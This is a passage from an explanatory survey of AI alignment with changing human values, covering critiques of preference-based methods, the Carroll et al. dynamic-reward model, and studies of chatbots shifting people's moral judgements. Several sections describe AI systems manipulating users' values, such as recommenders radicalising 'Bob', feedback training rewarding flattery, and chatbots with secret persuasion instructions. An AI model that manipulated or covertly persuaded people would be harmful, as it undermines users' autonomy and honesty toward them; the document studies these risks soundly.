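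A system also couldn't determine from these estimates which potentialities matter. The same method might show that Maya has a 90 per cent chance of scrolling even more if someone improves her feed.

A system that uses her stated aim to fill this gap still has to decide how much weight to give that aim. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, discuss Sherlock, an addict who keeps using a drug although he judges that he should stop. A system that follows standard economic theory might conclude from his behaviour that he really prefers the drug. A system that follows Aristotle will treat his judgement as his real aim and his drug use as weakness of will. Sparks and Wright think the Aristotelian system gets this case right. They add that economic theory gives no reason to favour Sherlock's wish to stop wanting the drug over his desire for it, because changing either would remove the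 conflict.

Their other example, Ebenezer, is harder. He is obsessed with money and neglects his friends, but he has no regrets, his words match his actions, and nothing in his behaviour suggests that he wants to change. A system could conclude that he would be better off caring about his friends only if it had a view about what is good for people. Sparks and Wright acknowledge that inferring good ends from behaviour seems less secure than inferring preferences. They also distinguish interpreting someone's objectives from helping to achieve them. A system could accept that Ebenezer wants money above everything else and still decline to help him ruin his life, although many people would call that paternalistic.

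### From what people value to what they ought to value

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue that imitating human values commits the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises only about what is. For example, "few people tell the truth" doesn't imply that lying is ethical. They call an approach mimetic if the machine copies what people do or say they value, which would make it only as honest as the average person. In an anchored approach, the machine's behaviour depends on a principle such as honesty.

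Kim and colleagues agree that an engineer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but they think this premise is false. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. They call the premise self-defeating, because people don't even want other people to have all the values they observe around them.

The engineer could instead argue that machines ought to have the values people endorse on reflection. This is more plausible, but people can endorse terrible things, and not only on impulse. Kim and colleagues point out, for example, that delegates at a Pennsylvania constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

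Observation still has a role in an anchored approach. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It worked well because its designers had chosen considerate pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. The designers made the ethical judgement about whom to copy, and the wheelchair didn't learn that judgement from the pedestrians.

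This objection is weaker when the question is what is good for one person. A desire theorist can say that Maya's good consists in getting what she wants, and can then use her behaviour as evidence of what she wants. The argument is valid, but it relies on the desire theory, which behavioural data cannot establish and a perfectionist would reject.

### The critique of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentism" for a cluster of ideas behind most of these methods. They divide it into four theses:

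1. People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and assess AI systems by that standard.
3. A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

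Against the first thesis, they argue that people depart from the Boltzmann rule systematically, not just at random. They also think reward functions poorly represent some things people care about. A reward function scores each state and action separately and adds up the scores. Whether Maya keeps a promise by visiting her aunt on Friday depends on what she said on Monday, so the function can't account for the promise unless the description of Friday's state includes Monday's conversation.

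If designers use a utility function that scores whole histories, it can explain any behaviour. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other fits perfectly but reveals nothing about what they value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that preferences leave out people's reasons. Suppose Maya and Noor both choose the same short novel over the same long one, Maya because of its style and Noor because of its length. Their preferences match, so a system with only this information could not determine which of them to offer a beautifully written 900-page book. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling choice in three stages. People evaluate their options in several ways, for example as beautiful or as easy, then weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and finally decide.

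Their main objection to the second thesis is that expected utility theory does not distinguish good preferences from bad ones, so a poisoner with consistent preferences can maximise expected utility. They also deny that rationality requires people to have a complete ranking of their options.

The third thesis becomes unclear when someone's preferences change or differ between contexts, because a system then has to choose which preferences to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the fourth thesis because combining preferences can hide disagreements about values. If half the raters prefer an answer because it is kind and the other half reject it because it is inaccurate, an average score will not show what they disagree about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace both theses with standards suited to a system's social role and negotiated by the people affected.

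Much of this critique applies to a narrow version of the behavioural view, which equates a person's values with the reward function that best fits their choices. Someone with a broader view can count the reasons people give as part of their present values, and can accept that people haven't compared all their options. Defenders of reward functions can also say that every alternative has drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that any representation of preferences has to balance expressiveness against being compact enough to use.

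They also accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing for another. Drivers will usually accept a slightly longer journey to avoid a toll, so a single number can represent what they want from a route fairly well. But Maya may never have decided how many pleasant evenings on her phone she would give up to become a reader, and if she hasn't, there is no such number for a system to find.

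## What should a system do when a person's values change?

Suppose that in January Maya tells an AI assistant to keep her off her phone in the evenings, even if she later asks it to stop, and in March she asks it to stop. A system that assumes her values are fixed has to treat one of these requests as a mistake. But she may have meant both, and then the system has to choose between what she wanted in January and what she wants in March. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind, for example by repeatedly telling her in February that everyone needs to unwind.

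*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a mathematical model of cases in which a person's values change.

### A model in which the rewards can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic reward model has a family of them, one for each condition the person might be in. Besides the usual states of the world *s* and actions *a*, it has:

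- a set Θ of "cognitive states", which include anything about the person that affects how they evaluate what the system does;
- transition probabilities *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which give the chance that action *a* leads from world *s* and cognitive state *θ* to world *s*′ and cognitive state *θ*′;
- a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state *θ*.

The transition probabilities cover both *θ* and *s*, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

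Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. By his original values, each showing is worth −100 and each step of doing nothing is worth 10. By a conspiracy theorist's values, each showing is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

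| Policy | Scored by Bob's original values | Scored by a conspiracy theorist's values |
|---|---|---|
| Always show | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never show | 100 | −1,000 |

Each Bob is certain which policy is best, and they disagree, so the model is normatively ambiguous. Even though the system has perfect information about both of Bob's reward functions, that information doesn't determine what it should do. This differs from the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which was that behaviour does not reveal a person's reward function.

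### Why influence pays

It may seem fair to score each action by the values Bob has at the time, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The first showing reaches Bob while he still has his original values, so it scores −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, so every later showing scores 100. Over *H* steps the total is

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

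Leaving Bob alone scores 10*H* over *H* steps. Over two steps, that is 20, compared with 0 for influencing him. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. So for any *H* above 2, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though he objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for models with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period the best policy under real-time reward is to bring the change about, even if doing so loses a lot of reward at first. For example, if changing someone loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point a day, the gains exceed the loss after 1,000 days.

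They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. This argument is about what the training rewards, and doesn't show how often real recommenders find strategies that change their users, or how much those users change.

A defender of real-time reward could say the scores must be wrong, because if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first showing far below −100. But the conspiracy theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. There is also no obvious unit for comparing how much the two Bobs care.

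Another suggestion is to treat Bob's values as part of the state, so that a single reward function covers all his conditions. The engineer must still decide whose opinion sets the reward for each state. The natural choice is Bob's opinion in that state, which makes this approach the same as real-time reward.

Making the system short-sighted helps only sometimes. A system that looks one step ahead will leave the original Bob alone, and it can't learn any manipulation that takes several steps. But it also ignores delayed harms, so it will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later leaves users disillusioned. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

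### Why the starting values are no safer

If changing Bob is the problem, a designer could score each option by his initial values. Influencing him then scores −100*H* and doing nothing scores 10*H*, so the system leaves him alone.

But Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the system starts learning his values. By those values, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 every time, so the best policy is to keep showing them. If Bob began to doubt the theories, the system would draw him back in. This is lock-in, which means preserving present values in a way that prevents later change, including improvement. Asking Bob about his values again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would have kept them, and therefore his answers, the same.

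Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot with the same fault. It learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them himself. They suggest that training a system on a reward model can work like this.

Scoring by starting values doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would lose the ambition and dislike the life, scoring every step at −10. By his starting values, the assistant should still talk him into poetry and keep him at it, even though this would change his values and make him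 miserable.

Few people would want the assistant to do this. But Derek said he would rather be a poet than be happy, and someone who thinks a good life can be unhappy might side with his earlier self. A developmental theorist would want to know whether Derek dislikes the life because poetry is wrong for him or because he has only just begun, which we can't tell from the −10.

Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story can reverse our judgement even if the mathematics stays the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people think that Diana's energised self has the better claim to speak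 for her, and don't think the same of Bob's conspiracy theorist self. So no formula that uses only the numbers can both protect Bob and nudge Diana to exercise.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, most of which resemble methods already in use or proposed by others. The table shows the best policy for Bob and for Derek under each notion.

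| Notion | Values that score each action | Bob | Derek | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Making people easier to satisfy can pay |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage poetry until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Encourage poetry | Lock-in, and sometimes influence as well |
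| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage poetry | No help in improving on that course, and sometimes unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, with a ban on altering how they develop | Do nothing | Leave him alone | Often forbids nearly everything |
| Myopic reward | Current values, looking one step ahead | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Encourage poetry | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
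| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Do nothing | Leave him alone | Often forbids everything |

Final reward is even more permissive of influence than real-time reward. A single showing is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile, because only the converted Bob gives a score. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. If flattery or a confident tone wins them over, the training rewards it. In Derek's case, the assistant stops encouraging him at the last step, presumably so that he longs for poetry again and looks kindly on the years he spent writing it.

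Privileged reward includes proposals to use idealised desires, such as coherent extrapolated volition. It works well if the designer has picked the right values, but the model provides no way to identify them.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of values without being worse by another. ParetoUD allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome. A tutor who teaches a child to read would probably qualify. But an objection from any one of those selves blocks an action, so the system can't nudge Diana if her tired self objects.

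The comparison with doing nothing also requires a system that can do nothing. A personal trainer can keep quiet, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. They examined only these eight, so they haven't ruled out a better one. Their reward functions score the system's actions, not changes of value as such, so the model can't directly represent Maya's wish to become someone who prefers novels. Adding such wishes would help with Maya and Diana, but less with Bob, since each of the two Bobs would wish to be as he is. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without any theory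 of changing selves.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

People who help each other acceptably probably pay attention to how a change in values comes about. This is central to the AI researcher Nora Ammann's argument in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Ammann concludes that a system can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Someone who worries only about manipulation might build a system that keeps people's values from changing at all.

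A critic could reject the first premise by saying that only people's means change, not their values. On this view, Maya always wanted pleasure and just found out that novels provide it. Ammann replies that you can explain away any change in values this way if you choose a sufficiently abstract value. "Maya wants pleasure" fits equally well whether she takes up novels, chess or drink, so we learn almost nothing about her from it. This is a good reply, although some apparent changes really are discoveries.

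For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process that produced it, not on whether the new value is good. Suppose one person comes to love jazz by going to concerts and listening patiently, and another because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her. They end up with the same taste, but only the cult's methods are objectionable.

The simplest criterion would be whether the person approves of the change afterwards, but Paul's contented vampires and the conspiracy theorist Bob would meet it, and perhaps the cult member would too.

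Approval beforehand has the opposite weakness. Diana, when tired, refuses a nudge she would soon be glad of, and Derek agrees to a life he will hate. Approval beforehand can also fail gradually, since people might approve each of 50 small changes just before it happens and end up with values that would have horrified them at the start.

Ammann's own suggestion is to judge a value change by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. The concert-goer could have gone home at any point, whereas the cult worked to take away the freedom to leave. A harder case is someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system kept playing videos about it. Nobody forced him to watch, but he didn't set out to change, the company wanted his attention, and the feed may have made it harder for him to stop and think. Ammann regards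 this case as partly legitimate and partly not, which seems right.

Self-determination can't settle every case. Small children direct very little of their own upbringing, yet some upbringings are plainly better than others. People also sometimes want to give up the ability to change their minds. Most participants in the phone experiment that Brown describes set limits they couldn't easily override. If legitimacy required that people be able to back out at any moment, an app that enforced those limits would count as coercive. It makes more sense to let people bind themselves, at least for a time, but then a system must sometimes enforce Maya's earlier choice over her later one.

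In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses, C. S. Lewis drew a different distinction, between teachers who initiate the young into a standard they accept themselves and "conditioners" who produce whatever values suit their purposes. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country is initiating him if the father believes it. If the father only thinks that such sons are useful, he is conditioning his son, as a poultry-keeper manages birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

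Lewis's test explains what is wrong with a company that makes people angry because anger keeps them watching, but a sincere fanatic would pass it. The test is also hard to apply to AI systems because it depends on what the teacher believes. For a recommender, the nearest equivalent is whether its designers would be willing to explain to users how it affects them, and whether it would still affect them that way once they knew.

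No single criterion gives the right answer in every case, but together the criteria rule out many changes. A change is illegitimate on almost any account if the person did not choose it, could not stop it and would have resisted it on learning how it worked. A designer can act on that without settling the harder cases.

Even a complete account of which value changes are legitimate would leave open whether to serve a person's old values or their new ones. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks this about people with dementia, who may stop caring about things that used to matter to them. He observes that we don't ordinarily consider people's past values when deciding what is best for them. A lifelong vegetarian with dementia, for example, might now ask for sausages every day. Nobody manipulated her, but she didn't direct the change either. Refusing her would frustrate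 the only wishes she now has, and agreeing would go against something she cared about for 50 years. Similarly, if a system illegitimately made Bob a conspiracy theorist, it doesn't follow that another system may change him back without his consent.

### When a system can alter what people want

The instruction "do what I want" becomes unclear once a system can change what people want. "Make it fit" is a clear instruction to a tailor who can alter only the suit. If he could also alter the customer, he could succeed by changing whichever was easier.

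If a system's goal is to give people whatever they want, it can change what they want without changing its own goal. By the standard of that goal, a population with simple wishes is as good as one with difficult wishes, and much easier to satisfy. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to tamper with that goal, just as someone who wants peace would refuse a pill that made him want war. But that reason doesn't stop the system from changing people's wishes.

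A system that millions of people consult every day will affect what they care about, even if it tries to follow an instruction to leave their values alone, because it has to choose what to mention first. Designers could still forbid the crudest methods of changing values, such as terrifying people or getting them addicted.

Designers could instead use the values people would have had without AI, which is the idea behind natural shifts reward. For one person and one app, researchers might estimate these values by comparing users with non-users. For a whole society, there may be no non-users left to compare. And if AI has transformed work, medicine and education, it is hard to say what people would think of these changes in a world where they had never happened.

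Values from a fixed date would be easier to use, because people in the 2020s left plentiful records of what they cared about. But the system would have to apply their opinions to technologies they never considered, and it would preserve their mistakes. Averaging people's values over time only delays the effect of a system's influence on them. If the target is the average of the past ten years, a system that shifts everyone's values today moves the target a tenth of the way after one year and all the way after ten.

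### Do conversations with AI change people's values?

The urgency of this question depends partly on how much AI systems already influence people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation could shift people's values when the system wasn't trying to persuade them. In the study, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas, and after reading each one they wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. Some participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think, without naming any values or recommending anything.

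People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal concerns, mainly achievement and power, than people who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and was similar for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

So the conversations changed what people had in mind while deciding, and probably not what they care about in general. That may still matter a great deal to someone who asks a chatbot about a job in another city and accepts it the same evening. Participants' ratings of the chatbots didn't predict how far they shifted, so a company could not detect the effect by asking users whether they were satisfied.

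The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

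| Condition | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings after the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion. That inference goes too far, because someone can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

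A more important weakness is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check because their ratings started at an average of about 5.5, which left little room for this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a simpler check would be to have the chatbot push some people away from the middle. Another weakness is that the study measured judgements about particular acts, and the effect on how severely people wanted those acts punished was inconsistent. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can change someone's mind about a case for two weeks, but weaker evidence that it can change a person's values.

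People's existing values can also limit a chatbot's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants discussed American defence spending with chatbots that all gave the same accurate facts, some framing them in pacifist terms and others in fiscally conservative terms. Participants' attitudes tended to move towards the chatbot's position when the framing matched their values, and away from it when the framing clashed with them. This is reassuring about crude persuasion, but a system that knows each user's values could avoid such clashes by framing its arguments to suit them.

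### Lock-in across a society

Experiments on individuals could miss a change that happens to everyone together. Suppose 1,000 people differ in how much they value tradition, and a language model learns from all of them and reports their average view. If each person moves a tenth of the way towards that average every month, the differences between them shrink to about 12 per cent of their original size after 20 months (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The average stays the same, so a survey that reported only averages would show no change.

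Too much trust makes this worse. Lena is 60 per cent sure of an opinion, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A model that learned the opinion from people like her agrees with it, and she treats its agreement as independent evidence as strong as her own. Each conversation like this multiplies her odds by 1.5. After ten, her odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, and she is 99 per cent sure without having learned anything new.

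*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) identifies the same two mechanisms, feedback and over-trust, in a more careful mathematical model. It defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs. In simulations, diversity fell before lock-in was complete, so a loss of diversity might serve as an early warning. The researchers then looked for such a loss in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the range of concepts narrowed when new model versions were released, and concluded that this partly supported the hypothesis. But new versions may also attract different users or tasks, and people can discuss fewer concepts with a chatbot without caring about fewer things.

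Lewis feared a more deliberate form of lock-in. He imagined a generation that could choose the values of all its descendants, who would be less free than anyone before them, however good their machines were. Carlsmith points out that people who hope to align very powerful AI systems could end up in a similar position. Even if everyone alive had a vote, they would be a tiny minority of the people their decision affected.

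*ProgressGym* (2024) raises the concern that AI systems trained on present-day values will entrench present-day moral blind spots, as a system trained in a slave-owning society might have helped to preserve slavery. The paper provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent different periods, and sets three challenges for alignment methods: keeping up with values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and managing the feedback that arises when people and AI systems influence each other. Methods that ignore time can't attempt any of these, so the paper includes two kinds of baseline, one that keeps learning and one that extrapolates from past trends.

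A system that extrapolates from historical texts learns from changes in values, which fixed-reward methods would treat as noise. But it can learn only how the values of people who wrote things down have changed, and its designers need their own moral judgement to call that change progress. For example, a system that extrapolated from European writing of the 1920s and early 1930s might well have predicted more nationalism, and its prediction would have been correct for some years.

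## Can AI serve what people could become without deciding it for them?

Even a correct forecast of what people will come to value is no reason for a system to hurry them towards it. But a system that ignored everything Maya might become would have to rely almost entirely on the record of her evenings. Several recent proposals try to avoid both mistakes. They differ in what counts as evidence of a person's aims, what the system should achieve, and who can correct it.

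### Working out why someone does something

The Stanford researchers behind *Behavior Latticing* infer people's motives from what they do on a computer, partly because people often struggle to explain their motives when asked. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The system collects a record of what the person does, such as their chats with an AI model or screenshots of their work.
2. A language model turns the record into plain observations. For example, Amy asked a chatbot to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then told it to stop because the result was too pretentious.
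3. A model groups observations that conflict with one another or form a pattern. One observation can belong to several groups.
4. For each group, the model writes an "insight", which is a guess at the motive behind the behaviour, and links it to the evidence. Amy seems to want AI to speed up her writing, but this conflicts with her strong personal voice.
5. The model then groups insights from different days or conversations in the same way, to separate lasting motives from passing ones.

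The researchers built an agent called Dawn that consults the two most relevant insights before it offers help. When one person was writing a report on AI and social media, an agent with information only about the task proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between apps more often when she felt unsure of her work, so it proposed dividing the report into small steps with scheduled breaks.

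In the first of two small studies, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. They gave the insights an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and −0.37 to the more factual statements that an earlier method produced. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the factual statements 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that the insights were deeper without being less accurate, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real difference. People also tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions of character, so mixing in some insights about other participants would have been a useful check.

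In the second study, 12 other people rated 140 proposed actions from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for an agent that knew only about the task. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These are ratings of proposals, so they don't show whether anyone's needs were better met a month later.

The system's mistakes are as informative as its scores. In one insight, it treated the time a participant spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less. The system could observe the competition, but its record didn't establish which activity should take priority. Another participant, who had recorded her screen during spring break, felt that the insights described who she was that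 week.

For Maya, the method might reveal that she looks up novels at lunchtime and scrolls mainly after late meetings. That would be much better evidence of what is going on than a count of her evenings, but it would also show whoever held it, in detail, when she is easiest to influence. The researchers acknowledge this danger and recommend explicit consent and user control over what the system collects.

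### Asking people, and telling them why

Brown would have recommender systems ask users what they want, because behaviour alone is ambiguous. His aim is authenticity, which for him includes acting on desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are.

Brown describes several ways to give users more control. Platforms could survey them, let them choose among feeds from independent providers, or offer a recommender they can talk to. Maya could tell hers to stop suggesting short clips after nine o'clock. He admits that many users ignore the controls platforms already offer, though more ambitious controls might appeal to them more.

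Giving users too much control can also get in the way of self-discovery. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If both services had shown her only what she asked for, she would probably never have seen them.

But a recommendation can mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts avoiding her relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means when they suggest something those users enjoyed. Engineers can't yet do this well for the most complex systems.

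The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds are no longer making up those minds themselves. Brown replies that House did not defer, because the recommendations raised a question and she answered it. This seems right, and it suggests a sensible use for Dawn's insights too. Asking Maya "You seem to scroll when you're tired. Is that right?" lets her say no, whereas silently rearranging her evenings would not.

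### When people have no answer yet

Asking people what they prefer works only if they have an answer. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a first-time hiker who wants boots. He knows his size and budget but has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain he can safely walk on. An assistant will learn nothing by asking him what lug depth he prefers.

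Saracay and colleagues model this with a "preference state" *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, the set of features that the person has a view on at turn *t* of the conversation. What the assistant says can add features to the set. A question is enough to add price, but the person may need to see examples before he has a view on a feature such as style, and he needs an explanation before he has one on lug depth. He then chooses among the assistant's recommendations using only the features in his final set, so he may overlook the ideal boots even if the assistant recommends them.

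To test these distinctions, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and to state a preference on ten features. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so the study doesn't show that these preferences would last, or that people would have liked the sweater.

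They also tested five language models on simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. A model could talk to a shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and it succeeded if the shopper picked the right one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all the shopper's preferences from the start, it succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time. When it had to help the shopper develop them, it succeeded 27.6 per cent of the time, and no model did better than 56 per cent on this harder task in any domain.

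The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they rarely volunteered explanations and tended to describe items by features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Encouragingly, this shows that better communication can help without changing the model. Newer models may also communicate better.

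However, each simulated shopper has a particular item in mind from the beginning, prefers whatever features that item has, and never forgets or changes a preference. So although Saracay and colleagues say that users "construct" their preferences, their simulated users only uncover them. Maya might uncover a taste for crime novels if an assistant gave her the first chapters of several books, but she would have to build the patience for a long novel by reading.

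### Limits on how much a system may change someone

Anyone who helps Maya build that patience will change what she cares about. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems inevitably influence people's preferences, and propose limits on how they do so. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. A system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only by strategies that satisfy five conditions:

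- **Inner coherence:** the system doesn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, the person wouldn't strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences don't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences don't become less accurate.
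- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The conditions work better together than separately. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would endorse the change in hindsight, but the fourth condition would rule it out because the system made his beliefs less accurate.

Bounded influence is harder to get right. Kanwal and Tran write Δ<sub>*t*</sub> for the distance at time *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those they would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They then require that

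ΣΔ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *B*, and that Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> at every *t*,

where *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ*<sub>max</sub> is a cap.

Suppose the weight Maya gives to reading would stay at 0.2 without an assistant. With one, it rises to 0.3 in the first month, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third, and stays there. Her distance from the baseline is 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3 for each of the remaining ten months, for a total of 3.3 over a year. If she lost interest after the third month and went back to 0.2, the total would be 0.6. The budget therefore penalises lasting growth much more than a passing interest. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but as written, it limits how far Maya may end up from the baseline, however slowly she gets there.

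A different baseline would help. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system's influence with a human tutor's. If a good tutor would also have brought Maya to 0.5, the distance is zero. But then whoever chose that baseline has decided that the change is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as one possible set and acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's present course is harmful, as in addiction. They offer the mathematics as a sketch and have not tested it on people.

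### Recording what matters to people

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the trouble to how systems represent values. Preference rankings leave out people's reasons. Written principles, such as the constitutions some developers use to train chatbots, can express more, but the paper objects that free text has no structure to separate a value from a slogan, or to guide a model when a principle is vague.

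Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record people's values along with the reasons for them and how they support one another. Such a model should distinguish what someone cares about from a fad or an addiction, and a considered change of mind from one caused by manipulation. If someone asks for help with their health, it might record that they want vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues also want institutions to use these models. At present, they argue, a user's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender, a count of daily users for the company, and revenue for the market.

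*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes one attempt to collect values in a structured form, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion, and summarises each answer as a value. Participants then look at pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgements form a graph that leads towards the values people consider wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89 per cent felt the process represented them well.

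The procedure suits the developmental view unusually well because it asks people both what they value now and which changes count as growth. But people can feel well represented and still be wrong about what is wise.

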